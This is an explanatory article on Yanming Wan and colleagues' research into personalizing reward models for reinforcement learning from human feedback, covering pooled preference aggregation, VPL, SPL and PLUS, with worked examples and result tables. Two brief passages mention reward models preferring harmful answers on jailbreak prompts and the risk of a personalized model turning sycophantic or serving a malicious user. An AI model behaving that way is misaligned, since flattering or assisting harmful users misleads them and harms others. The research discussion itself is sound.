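# Yanming Wan on personalizing reinforcement learning from human feedback

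## Yanming Wan and the problem with one reward model for everyone

Yanming Wan is a PhD student in computer science at the University of Washington who works on AI systems that infer what a particular person wants. Developers commonly train chatbots on human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, and training pushes the chatbot toward the kind of answer they pick. The standard method pools these choices into a single scoring model. Wan and several co-authors have argued since 2024 that the pooled model serves people badly when they disagree, and have built methods that learn about each user instead. The wider aim is called pluralistic alignment, which means making AI systems serve people with different values and preferences.

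Wan studied in the Yao Class, an undergraduate computer science programme at Tsinghua University in Beijing, from 2019 to 2023, and started a PhD in September 2023 with Natasha Jaques as adviser. From September 2024 to March 2025, Wan was also a student researcher at Google DeepMind. Wan's stated main goal is to "build AI models that can better understand human intentions", and the earlier papers fit that description. In 2022 Wan, Jiayuan Mao and Joshua Tenenbaum published *HandMeThat*, a benchmark in which a robot has to resolve an ambiguous request using the objects around it and the speaker's hidden goal. In *Infer Human's Intentions Before Following Natural Language Instructions*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) had a model explicitly infer the person's goal before planning any action. This method beat end-to-end approaches on HandMeThat.

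Poddar, Wan and colleagues make the case against a single reward model in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, a spotlight poster at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in December 2024. Its authors, in order, are Sriyash Poddar, Yanming Wan, Hamish Ivison, Abhishek Gupta and Natasha Jaques. An asterisk marks Poddar and Wan, a dagger marks Gupta and Jaques, and the note under the list reads "∗† = Equal Contribution".

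One of Wan's 2026 papers is a follow-up on describing users in short written summaries. ML Anthology, an index of machine-learning papers, lists it under the conference ICLR, with HyunJi Nam as first author and Wan as second. Wan is also third of seven authors on *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026), a study of writing assistants. LLMs, or large language models, are the kind of model behind chatbots.

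### How a reward model learns from comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has two phases. First, people pick the better of two outputs, many times over, and the developer uses their choices to train a reward model, which gives an output a score meant to predict how much people would prefer it. Then the developer uses reinforcement learning to train the policy, the model that acts or writes, to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

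To get from picks to numbers, the developer needs an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry-Luce (BTL) model. If outputs A and B have rewards r_A and r_B, then

P(A preferred to B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B)

The probability depends only on the gap between the rewards. A gap of 0 gives A a 50% chance of being chosen, a gap of 1 gives it 73%, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Fitting the reward model means finding the rewards that make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

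The BTL formula allows for people choosing inconsistently. If 70% of choices favour A, under BTL that means anyone asked repeatedly would pick A about 70% of the time. Poddar and colleagues accept this as a model of noise, but they object that the same 70% can also arise when seven people in ten firmly want A and three firmly want B, because the two groups have different utilities (how much each outcome is worth to them). In their example, one group of users likes detailed answers and the other likes concise ones.

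Anonymous comparisons of a single pair of answers can't show whether the split is noise or real disagreement. A second comparison from the same person would help. Suppose everyone answers two questions of the same kind. If the split is noise, a person's two picks agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²); if it is real disagreement, they agree every time. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys results showing that with one comparison per person, a population of indifferent people cannot be distinguished from one split evenly between strong opposing views, while two per person are enough, under mild conditions, to recover the whole mix of types.

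### What pooling does to the ranking

With the 70/30 split, the best fit sets sigmoid(r_A − r_B) to 0.7, so the reward gap is ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85. The reward model then ranks A first for every user, which is wrong for 30% of them. At 50/50 the gap is zero, and the reward model gives no guidance even if every user has a strong opinion.

The second phase can turn a reward gap of 0.85 into a large difference in how often the policy writes A and B. In the idealised solution that Halpern and colleagues give, the trained policy's probability for an answer is proportional to its starting probability times e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β measures how hard training pushes toward reward. If the policy starts out writing A and B equally often, it ends up writing A 70% of the time with β = 1, which mirrors the population, and almost 99% of the time with β = 5.

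The result can be odder with three answers. Suppose two equally large groups value short, medium and long answers at (3, 2, −3) and (−3, 2, 3) respectively, and everyone chooses according to BTL using their group's values.

| Comparison | Group 1 | Group 2 | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium beats short | 0.27 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| Medium beats long | 0.99 | 0.27 | 0.63 |
| Short beats long | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.50 |

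Medium beats both alternatives, so the reward model ranks it first even though it is nobody's favourite. Rewards of 0, 0.54 and 0 reproduce all three pooled frequencies exactly, so a developer who checked the reward model against the pooled data would find nothing wrong. The fit is exact only because the example is symmetric. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that a single BTL model cannot in general represent a mixture of different BTL models. In those cases, the developer could at least take the poor fit as a hint that something is wrong.

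Poddar and colleagues write mostly about harm to subgroups, as in the 70/30 example. Jaques went further in a July 2025 talk, *Personalization and pluralistic alignment of LLMs via reinforcement learning fine-tuning*, saying that averaging over users can give poor performance for all of them. The three-answer example fits this claim, though "poor" is a bit strong here, since everyone gets an answer worth 2 when they could have had one worth 3.

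### Hidden context and the Borda count

An earlier paper, *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023), shows that "averaging" is also a loose word for what the reward model does. It studies hidden context, the paper's term for anything that affects people's choices but is not an input to the reward model. One example is the annotator's identity. Another is whether the annotator was told to reward helpfulness or harmlessness, if the developer later mixes the two sets of labels.

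They proved that BTL fitting combines people's preferences by the Borda count, a voting rule that gives a candidate points according to its place on each ballot. For a reward model, the equivalent is an answer's average chance of beating another answer drawn at random. At the best fit, the win rate that the model predicts for each answer, averaged over its rivals, must equal the average win rate in the data, because otherwise adjusting that answer's reward would improve the fit. A higher reward always means a higher predicted win rate, so the rewards must follow the order of the observed win rates. The proof assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can give any answer any score. Real reward models are more constrained, and Halpern and colleagues describe a result in which a constrained model ranks two answers in the opposite order from every annotator.

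Borda count doesn't account for how strongly people prefer one answer to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. If, to use invented numbers, 80% of users lose 1 unit of utility from seeing the information and 20% gain 10, including it raises average utility by 1.2. But answers that include it lose 80% of comparisons, so the reward model learns to favour answers that leave it out. Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that the ranking does match average utility when hidden context acts like ordinary noise, spread in the same way over every answer. The two can differ when some answers divide people more than others.

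The rule also lets people gain by misreporting what they want, and its ranking depends on which rival answers happened to be in the data. Shirali and colleagues construct a case where raising one answer's share of the comparisons from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two, and no amount of extra data fixes this.

As a remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning (DPL), which gives each answer a distribution of possible scores instead of a single number. One version learns a mean μ and a variance σ² for every answer, and sets the probability that A beats B to Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. A large variance fits an answer that divides people better than a small one does, because such an answer can win about half its comparisons against almost any rival, whereas an answer that everyone finds middling beats bad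 answers and loses to good ones.

They tested DPL on a public dataset from Anthropic in which annotators judged half the comparisons for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. They measured r², the share of variation in scores that the answer itself explains. A low r² suggests hidden context. The mean-and-variance version of DPL gave 0.89 on the helpfulness half and 0.77 on the harmlessness half, but 0.53 on the two combined, even though it never received labels distinguishing them. A standard reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful response on 25% of jailbreak prompts (prompts written to trick a chatbot into misbehaving). Another version of DPL, with answers ranked by a pessimistic estimate of their score, reduced that to 13%, but its accuracy on helpfulness was two percentage points lower.

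DPL can detect disagreement among users, but it can't tell what a particular user prefers, because nothing about the user goes into the model. A developer could tell from a wide spread on the short answer that users are divided, but DPL gives the same distribution for a user who scores that answer +3 as for one who scores it −3. Poddar and colleagues set out to fill this gap by inferring something about each user from a few of that user's own choices. Ranking by pessimistic scores pushes further toward the compromise, because the worst case is −3 for a short answer and 2 for a medium one. In the three-answer example, DPL could not even reliably detect the disagreement, since the pooled frequencies are exactly those of a population that agrees.

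### When a compromise is the right answer

It is worth going back to that example and asking what a developer should do if everyone must get the same answer. Medium is worth 2 on average, and short and long are worth 0. The "nobody's favourite" answer is the best single choice by a wide margin, and the reward model got it right. It becomes a mistake only if the developer can serve the two groups separately, and even then only if the system can tell them apart. A system that guesses a user's group correctly with probability p, and answers accordingly, delivers 3p − 3(1 − p) on average. That beats the compromise only when p is above 5/6, or about 83%. (A system that knows when it is unsure could fall back on medium, which makes the bar less severe.)

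Other compromises are bad even when everyone must get the same answer. Shirali and colleagues give an example with three equal groups. The first values a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. The second has the reverse tastes, and the third values medium at 1 and the others at 0. Long and short each average 1.33 and medium averages 1, yet medium beats each of them with a little over 50% of the vote and ranks first. The fault here is in the aggregation rule, so a developer could also fix it without personalization, by aiming for the highest average reward. But Shirali and colleagues also show that nobody can learn the average reward from anonymous comparisons, so a better shared answer, like a personalized one, requires some record of who chose what.

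Some decisions have to be shared. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, compare the situation to a group choosing a restaurant. If people disagree strongly, they can eat in different places. A government that wants one AI system for all its citizens can't do that, and separate systems with different goals may conflict. Shirali and colleagues add cases where a common standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste.

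For such decisions, Conitzer and colleagues want developers to choose the aggregation rule deliberately. They expect the result to be fairer, to draw on more people's knowledge about questions of fact, and to win broader acceptance. The rule can change the outcome. In one of their examples, 23 voters rank three options. Borda picks C, which has the fewest first places, while of two other respectable rules, one picks A and the other B. RLHF uses something close to Borda because the standard training objective happens to produce it. One of their proposals is to first model each evaluator's preferences, then combine the predictions under an explicit rule. A personalized reward model does roughly the first step, so the two camps need many of the same methods.

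In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) argues that a reward model built for an average user fits no real person well, and that someone with minority preferences on formality, detail and style gets a model that is wrong on all three. Most users seem satisfied, but this is weak evidence against the argument because they have never tried anything better. Gârbacea calls personalization a Pareto improvement because people with unusual preferences gain and nobody else loses. The arithmetic above suggests that this holds only if the system infers its users' preferences accurately.

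Gârbacea also takes the dangers of personalization seriously, including manipulation, filter bubbles and users settling into their current values because the system makes them comfortable. Gârbacea's answer is "bounded personalization", which lets tone, length and technical level vary freely but requires safeguards such as transparency and user control on value-laden topics. Factual accuracy and protection from harm stay the same for everyone.

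Gârbacea's evidence against aggregation includes a study by Abdulhai and colleagues, who asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness and let 55 of them use an LLM. Heavy use was associated with a nearly 70% increase in essays that took no side. The increase is striking, but it is weak evidence against aggregation. Participants chose how heavily to use the LLM, and the study didn't compare models trained on pooled preferences with models trained on personal ones, so it can't show that a shared reward model caused the increase.

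Bounded personalization only partly solves the older problem, because somebody still has to decide which topics count as value-laden and what counts as harm, and people disagree about that too. Gârbacea would leave these decisions to transparent deliberation that people can contest, which is the kind of collective choice Conitzer and colleagues write about. Answer length is easier to handle, since one user's long answer doesn't affect other users.

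## Training a reward model that adapts to each user

Variational preference learning (VPL), which Poddar and colleagues published in 2024, keeps the BTL formula and gives the reward model a second input. Besides the output s that it scores, the model receives z, a vector representing one user's preferences. The probability that this user picks A over B becomes sigmoid(r(A, z) − r(B, z)), so two users with different values of z can rank the same two outputs in opposite orders.

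Nobody observes z, so VPL infers it from the user's own choices. VPL needs only ordinary RLHF data and a record of which choices came from the same person. It doesn't use age, nationality or other personal details.

### From a few choices to a reward

Training repeats these steps many times:

1. The developer picks a user, takes several of that user's recorded choices (the context), and sets aside another choice to predict.
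2. The encoder, a neural network, turns the context into a Gaussian distribution over z, with a mean μ and a spread σ for each number in the vector. A wide spread means the choices leave the user's preferences uncertain.
3. The training program draws one z from that distribution.
4. The reward model scores both options in the remaining comparison using that z, and the BTL formula turns the scores into a predicted choice.
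5. The training program adjusts both networks together to make the user's actual choice more probable, while penalizing the encoder for moving z far from a default distribution called the prior.

After training, both networks stay fixed. When a new user answers a few comparisons, the encoder computes z from the answers, and the reward model's scores change accordingly.

If y is the recorded choice between A and B, the quantity to maximize is

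E_{z∼q}[log p(y | A, B, z)] − β · KL(q(z | context) ‖ p(z))

averaged over users, contexts and comparisons. Here q is the encoder's distribution and p(z) is the prior, typically a standard Gaussian with mean 0 and spread 1 in every dimension. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far q has moved from the prior. It is the average of log q(z) − log p(z) over draws from q, and it equals zero when the two distributions match. With a standard Gaussian prior it comes to ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²) per dimension, so an encoder that places a user at μ = 2 with σ = 0.5 pays about 2.3 there. Poddar and colleagues leave the weight β out of their main formula but include it in their training algorithm. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, restate the objective with β written in.

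The penalty comes from an approximation. Ideally the developer would maximize the probability of the recorded choice averaged over every z the user might have:

log p(y | A, B) = log ∫ p(y | A, B, z) p(z) dz

A neural network computes the reward, so this integral has no closed form. Computing it on a grid is also infeasible, since z has 512 or 1,024 dimensions in the language experiments. VPL instead samples from q, which concentrates on values of z that fit the user. Multiplying and dividing by q inside the integral turns it into an average over q, and moving the logarithm inside that average gives the objective above with β = 1. Because the logarithm is concave, this move cannot raise the result, so the objective is a lower bound on the true log-likelihood. This bound is usually called the evidence lower bound, or ELBO.

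The choice of β can determine whether learning about the user improves the objective. Suppose two equally common types of user disagree about every pair. A model that ignores z gives each choice a probability of 50%, for a log-probability of −0.69. Perfect knowledge of the type would raise the log-probability to 0, but an encoder that perfectly separates the two types incurs an average KL penalty of at least 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2. If the objective subtracts that penalty in full for every predicted choice, learning about the user at best leaves the objective unchanged. It improves the objective only when β is below 1 or when one penalty covers several choices by the same person. Poddar and colleagues cycled β between 0 and 1 in their robot experiments and used far smaller values for language. Kim and Kim later found that VPL's encoder can stop telling users apart, a failure called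 posterior collapse.

A policy can also take z as an input. In the robot experiments, the developers started from recorded movements without rewards, drew values of z from the prior, and used r(s, z) to label the movements with rewards. They trained a single policy to act well for whatever z it received. The KL penalty helps here because if real users' values of z lie near the prior, the policy has already trained on similar ones.

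### Fitting the method to a language model

For a chatbot, s is a prompt together with a response. Eight past choices contain sixteen of these pairs, which make a very long input. Poddar and colleagues shorten it by running each pair through a pretrained language model once, in advance, and keeping only an embedding, the vector that the model computes at the last token. They then freeze the embeddings.

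A small network then merges the embeddings of the chosen and rejected responses into one vector per choice. A self-attention layer combines these vectors, weighting each choice according to the others, and the encoder outputs μ and σ. Another small network takes the embedding of a new response, joined to a sampled z, and outputs the reward.

Poddar and colleagues also say they fine-tune the language model with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. This seems to conflict with the frozen embeddings. Most likely, they freeze the model when embedding past choices and fine-tune it for scoring new responses. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) does this in its reimplementation, though it also changes other parts of the original code.

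With larger datasets, Poddar and colleagues found that they had to reuse each training example. They made four or eight copies of each labelled comparison and paired each copy with a different sample of the same user's past choices. This probably helps because the encoder has to find what those samples have in common and can't just associate one context with one answer.

### Putting users on a common scale

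Comparisons show which option a user prefers but not the scale of the rewards. Poddar and colleagues illustrate this with two reward functions, one giving A and B rewards of 100 and 50, the other 50 and 0. BTL fits both equally well because the gap is 50 in each. The example therefore shows only that adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the predictions. It doesn't explain why one user's rewards would be ten times as spread out as another's.

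Near-certain choices do explain it. A reward gap of 5 gives A a 99.3% chance, and a gap of 10 gives it 99.995%. If a user always picks A, a larger gap always fits slightly better, because the predicted probability reaches 100% only at an infinite gap, as *Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (2024) points out for reward models in general. Beyond a gap of 5 or so, the data hardly constrain the scale, and the final value depends on arbitrary details such as when training stopped. To counter this drift, *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) adds a KL term that restrains the gap during training. VPL's KL penalty applies to z, not to the rewards, so it doesn't restrain the gap directly.

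When one policy learns from everyone's rewards, the drift can let users with large rewards dominate its training. It also makes it hard to find the states on which users disagree.

Poddar and colleagues' remedy, VPL-SPO, replaces the raw reward of a state with its average probability of beating the states in a comparison set of 1,000, given the same z. The name comes from Self-Play Preference Optimization, which *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) introduced for cyclic preferences, where people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. In that method, the policy generates several attempts at a task, and each attempt's reward is the share of the others that it beats. VPL-SPO instead compares each state with a fixed set of recorded states.

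For example, three states might have rewards of 0, 5 and 10 for one user, and 0, 50 and 100 for another. If the comparison set is those three states, the rescaled rewards are about 0.17, 0.50 and 0.83 for both users.

This is the Borda score again, but calculated for one user at a time, so rescaling never changes that user's ranking. But rescaling discards some information about how much better one state is than another, and the spacing between scores depends on which states are compared. A policy that adds up rewards over many steps could therefore make different trade-offs.

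In a simulated maze, VPL-SPO produced more successful policies than unscaled rewards or two simpler corrections. Dividing by the average reward failed badly, but dividing by the largest reward worked about as well as VPL-SPO in a separate robot-arm task, so the more complex correction isn't always necessary.

### Choosing what to ask

Some questions reveal much more than others about a user. Poddar and colleagues built a small dataset called Pets in which every user likes birds best and rabbits least. One type of user prefers dogs to cats, and the other prefers cats. Asking "dogs or cats?" therefore reveals a user's type, whereas every user gives the same answer to "birds or rabbits?"

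VPL measures the value of a question by mutual information, the average amount by which its answer reduces uncertainty about z. Suppose a new user is equally likely to be either type, and each type gives its preferred answer to "dogs or cats?" 90% of the time. (In Pets they always do.) Before the question is asked, both answers are equally likely, so the uncertainty about the answer is 1 bit. If the user's type were known, 0.47 bits would remain. The answer therefore gives 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits of information about the type. "Birds or rabbits?" gives none, because both types answer it the same way.

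A second dogs-or-cats question adds only about 0.21 bits on average because it partly repeats the first, so it makes sense to judge a set of questions together, as VPL does. The program samples many sets of two to eight comparisons, runs the encoder on every possible combination of answers to each set (256 for eight questions), and keeps the set with the highest mutual information. This search happens once, after training, so every new user gets the same questions, and earlier answers don't affect later questions.

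Poddar and colleagues simplify the calculation by treating all combinations of answers as equally likely. This is reasonable for the choice between dogs and cats but wrong for the choice between birds and rabbits, because nobody chooses rabbits. The estimated value of such a question can then depend on what the encoder outputs for an answer that never appeared in training.

Poddar and colleagues tested the selected questions on simulated robot tasks, where policies adapted to users better than with randomly chosen questions. They report the same performance with half as many questions, but their appendix gives the figures as about two instead of about eight, which would be a quarter as many. They didn't test question selection on language models.

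### Tests on simulated robots

The robot experiments used simulated users with known goals. In the maze, each user wanted the robot to reach one of two coloured locations. In the robot-arm task, users disagreed about where on a table a box should go. A household robot had to put a bowl in one of five places. In a final task, it tidied kitchen items by function or by material, depending on the user.

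VPL's policies succeeded more often than policies trained with BTL or DPL rewards in all four tasks. In the maze, they did about as well as a policy given each user's true goal, while the pooled reward led the robot to a wrong location. In the bowl task, most users favoured the desk, and the BTL reward model matched the majority's preference. VPL also still did better with ten goals in the maze and with 100 users in the bowl task.

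These results are encouraging, but the two household tasks are simpler than they sound. The robot has ready-made movements and makes only one decision, such as which of five places to use. In the tidying task, some questions were uninformative because they concerned items that every user would put in the same place, so accuracy rose as the robot asked more questions.

### Tests on language models

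Poddar and colleagues adapted the second language dataset, UltraFeedback-P, from UltraFeedback, a public collection of responses with separate scores for helpfulness, honesty, instruction-following and truthfulness. Kim and Kim note that GPT-4 gave the scores. Each artificial user judges responses by one of these scores and always picks the response with the higher one.

The version with two types has a helpfulness user and an honesty user, and keeps only the pairs on which they disagree, about 4,000 for each user. The version with four types removes pairs on which all four agree, leaving about 7,500 per user. The 2024 results, as the share of choices predicted correctly, were:

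| Test | BTL | DPL | VPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets, all comparisons (GPT-2) | 94.92% | 95% | 100% |
| Pets, dogs against cats only (GPT-2) | 63.27% | 70.62% | 100% |
| UltraFeedback-P, two types (GPT-2) | 49.84% | 49.57% | 74.75% |
| UltraFeedback-P, four types (GPT-2) | 53.48% | 52.92% | 61.49% |
| UltraFeedback-P, two types (Llama-2-7B) | 47.17% | 49.51% | 76.41% |

The GPT-2 figures are averages of three training runs with different random seeds, and the Llama-2-7B figures come from one run each. Both models are small and old by current standards.

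The BTL scores depend heavily on how Poddar and colleagues built the datasets. In Pets, users disagree about only one of the six possible pairs of animals, so a reward model with no information about the user can still score above 90%. In the two-type version of UltraFeedback-P, they disagree about everything, so a single reward model can't score much above 50%. The gain of 25 percentage points therefore measures performance only on disagreements. Ordinary users agree about many answers, so the average gain for them would probably be smaller.

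Still, an accuracy of 74.75% means that the encoder was identifying users. Suppose the encoder identifies a user's type correctly with probability a, and the reward model ranks a pair correctly for a given type with probability b. If the errors are independent, accuracy is ab + (1 − a)(1 − b), since a wrong type and a wrong ranking cancel out. If both parts do better than chance, each must be right at least 74.75% of the time to reach this accuracy.

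Identifying a user's type was easy in this test, though. Each context came from a fixed survey of 100 comparisons for GPT-2 or 16 for Llama-2-7B, and the two types disagree on every question in it. An encoder that memorized the questions could therefore identify the type from one answer, without learning what generally makes a response honest or helpful. Poddar and colleagues acknowledge the fixed survey as a limitation and want future versions to learn from preferences that come up in conversation.

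Four types were harder to tell apart, partly because some of them agree on some questions. Poddar and colleagues also trained VPL and BTL on only the honesty user's choices from the four-type data. VPL scored 77.16% and BTL 77.04%, so VPL's additions didn't lower its score when there was no disagreement to model. If about 77% is achievable for the other three types as well, VPL closed only about a third of the gap between the pooled reward model and one trained for each type.

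They also flipped some of the users' survey answers at test time. VPL still beat the earlier methods with 25% of answers flipped, and longer contexts made it more robust. One would expect the same from simple voting. If every question separates two types of user and a quarter of the answers are wrong, the majority of eight answers points to the right type about 93% of the time, counting ties as coin tosses, compared with 75% for two answers. With half the answers flipped, they carry no information, and VPL did no better than BTL. But independent random flips are easy to average out. Real people may be inconsistent in more systematic ways, for example by caring about honesty on medical questions and style in stories.

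Poddar and colleagues say they used synthetic users because large datasets of real people's differing preferences didn't yet exist. They also warn that a personalized model could become sycophantic or go along with a malicious user, and suggest letting the designer list topics on which the model shouldn't personalize.

All the language tests measured the accuracy of the reward model. Poddar and colleagues didn't train a chatbot on its rewards, so they couldn't check whether users would get better answers. The language tests also used little or none of the full method's KL penalty. They list its weight, β, as 0.0001 for Pets and 0.0 for UltraFeedback-P. When β is zero, nothing keeps users' values of z near the prior from which the policy's training values come. A developer could draw z from the encoder's outputs for real users instead, but the encoder's estimate of its uncertainty, σ, would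 still be unreliable. Without the penalty, some single value of z always predicts at least as well as a spread of values, so training tends to shrink σ even when a user's answers are ambiguous. Poddar and colleagues suggest that a chatbot could decline to answer when it remains too uncertain about the user, but this would require σ to reflect how uncertain it should be.

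## Checking whether the model has learned who the user is

A personalized reward model can score fairly well without learning anything about its users, because people agree on many comparisons. The simplest check is to train an ordinary BTL model on the same data and see whether the personalized one does better. In March 2026, Kim and Kim reported that VPL often fails this check. They attributed the failure to posterior collapse, in which the encoder stops telling users apart and the reward model learns to ignore z.

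### How to spot a collapsed encoder

Kim and Kim suggest two causes. The encoder must compress several long texts and some noisy choices into one vector, so its output is unstable and the reward model does better by not relying on it. The reward model also receives the whole prompt and response, which is often enough to predict the choice without information about who is choosing. Once z stops improving the predictions, nothing offsets the KL penalty, which pulls every user's distribution back to the prior.

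One test swaps the chosen and rejected answers in every pair of a user's past choices, to imitate a user with opposite tastes, and runs the encoder again. The topics and wording stay the same, so any change in the encoder's output, z, must come from the choices. On the Pets data with Llama-3.2-3B, the mean of z reversed sign (μ_swap ≈ −μ) and the spread stayed the same. With the larger Llama-3.1-8B, the outputs for the original and swapped choices became identical as training went on. Another test replaces the user's z with random noise from the prior. In collapsed runs, this made almost no difference to the predictions.

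Kim and Kim also counted the active dimensions of z, meaning those where the variance of the encoder's mean across users is above 0.005. With four user types, none of VPL's 1,024 dimensions was active at any of the three KL weights they tried, on either Llama model. With Llama-3.2-3B, VPL predicted 57.0% of choices, against 57.1% for BTL.

With two types, the share of active dimensions on the same model was 0%, 88% and 14% as the KL weight rose from 3 × 10⁻⁷ to 3 × 10⁻⁵. Accuracy stayed between 62.0% and 62.4%, and BTL scored 62.3%. A high share of active dimensions therefore doesn't show that z is useful, although a share of zero shows that it is useless. For example, z may vary with the topics of the questions a user answered. The swap test should detect this, but Kim and Kim report it only for Pets.

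### Turning the swap test into a repair

Their own method, Swap-guided Preference Learning (SPL), trains the encoder to pass the swap test. It adds this term to the loss:

½(1 + cos(μ, μ_swap)) + η · ½(1 − cos(ℓ, ℓ_swap))

Here ℓ is the logarithm of the variance, η is a small weight (0.1), and cos is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and −1 for opposite ones. An encoder that ignores the user's choices has μ = μ_swap, so the left half of the sum is at its maximum of 1. That half is 0 when the two means point in opposite directions.

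SPL also shifts and rescales z in each of two learned transformations, so z's distribution can take more complicated shapes than a Gaussian. The shift uses only the part of the encoder's extra output that reverses under a swap, and the scale uses only the rest. The reward model then uses z to adjust the response's embedding, whereas VPL joins z to the embedding.

SPL scored 61.6% on Llama-3.2-3B with four types, 4.5 percentage points above VPL. With two types, its lead was only about one point. The extra loss term does little by itself. On Llama-3.1-8B with four types, it left no dimensions active and accuracy at 57.2%. Accuracy was 59.1% with the transformations alone and 62.1% with both.

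### Why VPL did so much better in 2024

On two user types, Poddar and colleagues found that VPL scored about 25 points higher than BTL, while Kim and Kim found no gap. One difference is that Poddar and colleagues set the KL weight to zero for this dataset, while Kim and Kim always kept it above zero. But Kim and Kim's weights were tiny. At 3 × 10⁻⁶, even a KL divergence of 1,000 adds only 0.003 to the loss, and an encoder can separate two types with a divergence of about 0.7. The penalty is therefore very unlikely to have prevented the model from learning about users, although it could have made z collapse if z was already useless.

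The data probably matter more. In 2024, BTL scored 50% on two user types who disagreed about every pair. It scored 62% in 2026, which is possible only if at least 24% of the comparisons were free of such disagreement.

The dataset sizes suggest where these comparisons came from. Kim and Kim list 55,636 training examples for two types and exactly twice as many for four, so each type contributes the same number to both versions. In Poddar and colleagues' 2024 data, the two-type version had about half as many pairs per user as the four-type version, because they had removed every pair on which the two types agreed. Kim and Kim most likely kept such pairs.

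This would also help to explain the collapse. If users often agree, the reward model can improve a good deal without z, so the encoder gets a weaker training signal than it would if users always disagreed and using z were the only way to improve. VPL may therefore work best on data from which the agreement has already been removed. This can't be the full explanation, because Poddar and colleagues also had VPL eight points ahead with four types, where some agreement remained. Running both methods on one dataset with a KL weight of zero would help to settle the question.

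### Describing the user in words

Wan's next paper on the problem, *Learning to summarize user information for personalized reinforcement learning from human feedback* (Nam, Wan and colleagues, 2025), replaces the vector with a written summary. It introduced Preference Learning Using Summarization (PLUS), in which a language model, the summarizer, reads a few of a user's past choices and describes what the user likes, usually in under 50 words. The reward model reads this summary along with the prompt and response.

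Nobody has a set of correct summaries for the summarizer to imitate, so it learns by reinforcement learning. Its reward for a summary z is

log sigmoid(r(A, z) − r(B, z))

where A is the response that the user actually chose and B is the one the user rejected. If the summary leads the reward model to give the real choice a 90% chance, the reward is −0.11; if it leaves the chance at 50%, the reward is −0.69. Training alternates between improving the summarizer with the reward model fixed and improving the reward model on fresh summaries.

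On Pets, an untrained summarizer sometimes wrote that a user liked short, factual information, which was true of the chosen sentences but irrelevant. After training, it wrote that the user wanted to hear about cats. Training the summarizer and reward model together mattered more than their size. When GPT-4o wrote the summaries for a 3-billion-parameter reward model, accuracy on two UltraFeedback types was 59.3%. A 3-billion-parameter summarizer and a half-billion-parameter reward model, trained together, reached 69.4%.

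The table gives accuracy in per cent for the smaller reward model. In the last column, the reward model receives a true description of the user's preferences or, for PRISM, the user's own survey ratings.

| Test | BTL | VPL | PLUS | Preferences given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, two types | 58.1 | 58.4 | 69.4 | 69.1 |
| UltraFeedback, four types | 53.5 | 54.2 | 62.1 | 70.6 |
| Pets, unfamiliar animals | 49.5 | 44.8 | 93.7 | 100 |
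| PRISM, known users | 59.8 | 60.4 | 62.9 | 62.6 |
| PRISM, new users | 62.9 | 59.1 | 59.7 | 62.3 |

With two user types, PLUS did as well as a reward model given the user's type, so its summaries must have captured nearly everything useful about that type. With four, it closed about half the gap to that model. VPL barely beat BTL on either, but it had less information than in 2024, with two to four past choices in each context instead of up to eight. BTL's 58% on two types also suggests that users again agree more in these data than in the original set, although Nam and colleagues say they removed comparisons on which all users agreed.

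For the unfamiliar animals, the researchers trained on users who preferred cats or dogs and tested on users who preferred birds or rabbits. VPL did no better than chance, which is unsurprising because training had not taught it to represent a preference for birds or rabbits in z. Text summaries carry over to new preferences much more easily. Even the untrained summarizer reached 85.8%, so most of the advantage came from using text rather than from training the summarizer.

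### Real users

PRISM is a dataset of conversations between 1,500 people in 75 countries and about 20 language models. Nam and colleagues trained on conversations from 1,000 of these people and predicted their choices in conversations left out of training. PLUS scored 3.1 points higher than BTL, but only 1.1 points higher than DPL, which scored 61.8% without using any information about individual users. With about 1,000 test comparisons, each figure has a margin of error of roughly three points.

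Personalization made results worse for 308 new users. The non-personalized models, BTL and DPL, scored 62.9% and 65.3%, ahead of VPL, PLUS and even the reward model that was given the users' survey ratings. Nam and colleagues attribute this to the small size of the dataset relative to the variety of people in it. That may be right, but a developer with this much data would still have served new users better without personalization.

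Nam and colleagues' most striking result is that GPT-4o's responses won 72% of comparisons against its default responses when it had a PLUS summary of the user. Another reward model, not a person, judged these comparisons, using each user's survey ratings of qualities such as creativity and factuality. That model predicted only about 62% of real choices in PRISM, and it may also favour qualities that the summaries encourage for every user, such as detail and balance. Giving GPT-4o a different user's summary would show how much of the 72% depends on having the right one, but the paper doesn't report that comparison.

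In a better test, GPT models had to predict what PRISM users had actually chosen. For new users, the summary raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 65.9% to 72.1%, but the stronger GPT-4.1 scored 74.4% with or without it.

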